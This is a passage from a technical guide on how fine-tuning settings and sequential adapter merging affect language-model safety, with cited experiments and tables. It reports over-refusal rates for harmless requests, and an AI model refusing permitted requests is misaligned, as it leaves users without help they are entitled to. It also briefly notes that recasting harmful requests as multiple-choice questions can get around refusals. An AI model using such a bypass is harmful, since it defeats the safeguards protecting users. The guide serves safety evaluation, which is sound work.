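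Lower learning rates also did better in safety tests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate increased harmful answers substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. When Qi and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at each of four batch sizes.

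Neither experiment compared models that had learned the task equally well. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the higher learning rate generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would tend to choose the less safe model. The lower rate may have preserved more safety partly because the model learned less.

The practical approach is to start with a low learning rate, raise it by a factor of two or three at a time, allow the slower runs more epochs, and keep the lowest rate that reaches the target. Even a low rate does not guarantee that a model keeps its safety behavior. Mistral-7B, which gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the requests before training, became substantially less safe at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

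Batch size needs the same treatment, since larger batches mean fewer steps in the same number of epochs.

### Training length

The evidence on general ability and on safety supports different stopping times. O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, while the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved. The models' general ability to follow instructions often declined. One fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend about two epochs.

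For Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, however, stopping there could have kept one of the least safe checkpoints. Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 models had harmfulness rates of 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% after one, three and five epochs, a small improvement with longer training. Fraser and colleagues saw no improvement. Because these results are mixed, the only safe policy is to test the checkpoints.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the end of a shorter run because the learning rate usually falls toward zero by the end of training. O'Neill and colleagues compared a falling rate with a constant one over eight epochs. Validation loss was nearly the same, but IFEval accuracy was 39% with the falling rate and 15% with the constant one. This was a single comparison, and it measured general forgetting rather than the loss of safety behavior. Still, a developer who prefers the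 second-epoch checkpoint of a five-epoch run could train a new model for two epochs and test that too.

More data helps more than more passes over the same data, at least for task performance. When O'Neill and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples but kept the total number of examples processed the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

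### Capping alpha

Xie and Alanwar used their formula for the intruder threshold to set a limit on alpha for each weight matrix:

1. Compute the critical strength θ, at which a new direction should become dominant, from the matrix's original singular values.
2. Train an adapter with ordinary settings as a calibration run, and measure the top singular value of its scaled update, γσ₁(BA).
3. If this value is above 0.7θ, multiply alpha by 0.7θ/(γσ₁(BA)). Otherwise, leave alpha alone.
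4. Train a new adapter from the beginning with the adjusted alphas.

Suppose a matrix has a critical strength of 3, and the top singular value of the scaled update is 4. The intruder threshold is s* = 3/4 = 0.75. Since this is below 1, the adapter is past the threshold at its trained strength. The target is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so alpha should be multiplied by 2.1/4 = 0.525 before retraining. An alpha of 32 would become 16.8. If another matrix has the same critical strength but its update has a top singular value of 1.5, that is below 2.1, and alpha would stay at 32.

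The value of 4 has to come from the calibration run because the original weights determine θ but not how strong the adapter will become. The calculation also assumes that BA will grow to about the same size in the second run. Training could partly offset a lower alpha by enlarging BA, so it's worth measuring the top singular value again after that run.

Xie and Alanwar tested the cap on rank-256 math adapters for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and separately tried halving the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴. In the table, forgetting is the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2.

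| Model | Setting | Forgetting | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Default | +4.71 | 64.6% |
| Mistral | Alpha capped | +1.77 | 66.0–68.4% |
| Mistral | Learning rate halved | +1.12 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | Default | +0.35 | 83.8% |
| Qwen | Alpha capped | +0.34 | 82.4% |
| Qwen | Learning rate halved | +0.14 | 83.0% |

The accuracy range for the capped Mistral adapter covers several versions of the rule. With 500 test problems, none of the accuracy differences within a model is clearly larger than chance would produce. The cap therefore removed 62% of Mistral's forgetting without a clear drop in task accuracy. It also recovered about half of the 9.2 points that the default adapter had lost on HellaSwag.

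Halving the learning rate worked even better, cutting the share of Mistral's matrices past their thresholds from 91% to 27%. By Chen and colleagues' formula, halving the rate reduces the change per step to a quarter, whereas multiplying alpha by 0.525 only about halves it. The measured effect was less than fourfold, as the median threshold rose from 0.65 to 1.49, making the adapter's strongest direction about 2.3 times weaker relative to the critical strength.

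A target of 0.7θ also leaves less margin than it seems to, because in practice intruders appear at smaller updates than the formula predicts. In Xie and Alanwar's Mistral adapters, about half the matrices had an intruder once the update reached 0.61θ.

Choosing a separate alpha for every matrix brought little benefit. A single alpha with the same average strength gave slightly worse perplexity and no visible loss of accuracy. Most developers could skip the per-matrix calculation and either lower alpha everywhere or halve the learning rate.

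The thresholds are more useful for deciding whether to make either change at all. The default Mistral adapter was at about 1.5 times its median threshold, while the Qwen adapter was at less than half of its own, and neither change helped Qwen much. Xie and Alanwar present the cap as a way to avoid trying several settings, but calibrating and retraining takes two runs, the same number as trying the default learning rate and half of it. They also haven't tested whether their calibration carries over between model families.

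This calculation doesn't show whether a model has kept its refusals. Xie and Alanwar didn't measure refusals, and a model may lose them while staying below every threshold. Their fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B stayed below every threshold, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples destroyed most of the same model's refusals. The data and training settings differed, but the contrast is large enough that the thresholds shouldn't be used as a safety test.

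### Checking refusals and coherence

The safety test should cover several checkpoints that reach the accuracy target, not only the final one. Measuring the perplexity of the answers and reading a sample of them will show whether the model is still coherent.

Multiple-choice safety questions can be used to test a model that will only give one-letter answers, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that rewriting harmful requests as forced choices can itself get around refusals. The original model therefore needs to answer the same questions for comparison.

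At least two judges are needed, one for whether the model complied and one for whether the answer was harmful. Even a judge trained for the purpose makes mistakes. The one Fraser and colleagues used had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 81% with human labels. A third measure should count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would pass the other two.

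Each setting needs training runs with several seeds, and random sampling of the answers adds further variation. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying on 5.1% of harmful prompts at temperature 0, where its word choice is least random, and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. Tests should therefore use the finished product's temperature and sample several answers per request.

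Measurements of the model's internal states can't replace these tests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared two ways of adding safety examples to Mistral's training. One left the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, and the model gave harmful answers to 46.7% of requests. The other turned the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718, and the model gave harmful answers to 1.0%.

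### Merging adapters one after another

Merging several adapters in sequence calls for extra care. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained rank-16 adapters on three harmless tasks: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They merged each adapter into the model before training the next, and repeated the experiment for all six task orders. They tested safety with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

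The average rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B. It rose in every training order, but by very different amounts, with Llama's final rate ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%. When Llama was trained on the science questions first, its rate was only 10.4% after that step, but the orders that put them last ended at 47.7% on average. Testing each adapter on the original model would therefore not have predicted the result.

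About two thirds of the average increase in Llama, and nearly three quarters in Mistral, had already occurred after the first adapter, so merging explains only part of the increase. The models lost much of their safety behavior, but their performance on the earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average, so task scores alone would not have revealed the loss.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. In one version, the model learned to imitate the refusals and helpful answers in the examples. In the other, it learned to reproduce the original model's output scores on them (distillation). The table gives averages over three of the task orders. The harmless requests resemble unsafe ones.

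| Training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, harmless requests refused | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With imitation | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Distillation suits a model whose original behavior is worth keeping, such as Llama's low rate of harmful answers, but it also preserves faults, such as Llama's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Imitation can make a weak model much safer, but it can also cause many more unnecessary refusals. Task scores stayed similar with both methods.

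The choice of safety examples matters too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on single tasks, with safety examples amounting to 1% of the training data. The average rate of harmful answers was 59.2% when they chose the examples at random and 13.7% when they chose ones that the model should have refused but didn't.

Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the accumulation. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend this on the basis of general forgetting. If the application requires merging, developers should merge the adapters in the order they will use in practice and run the full set of safety tests after each merge.
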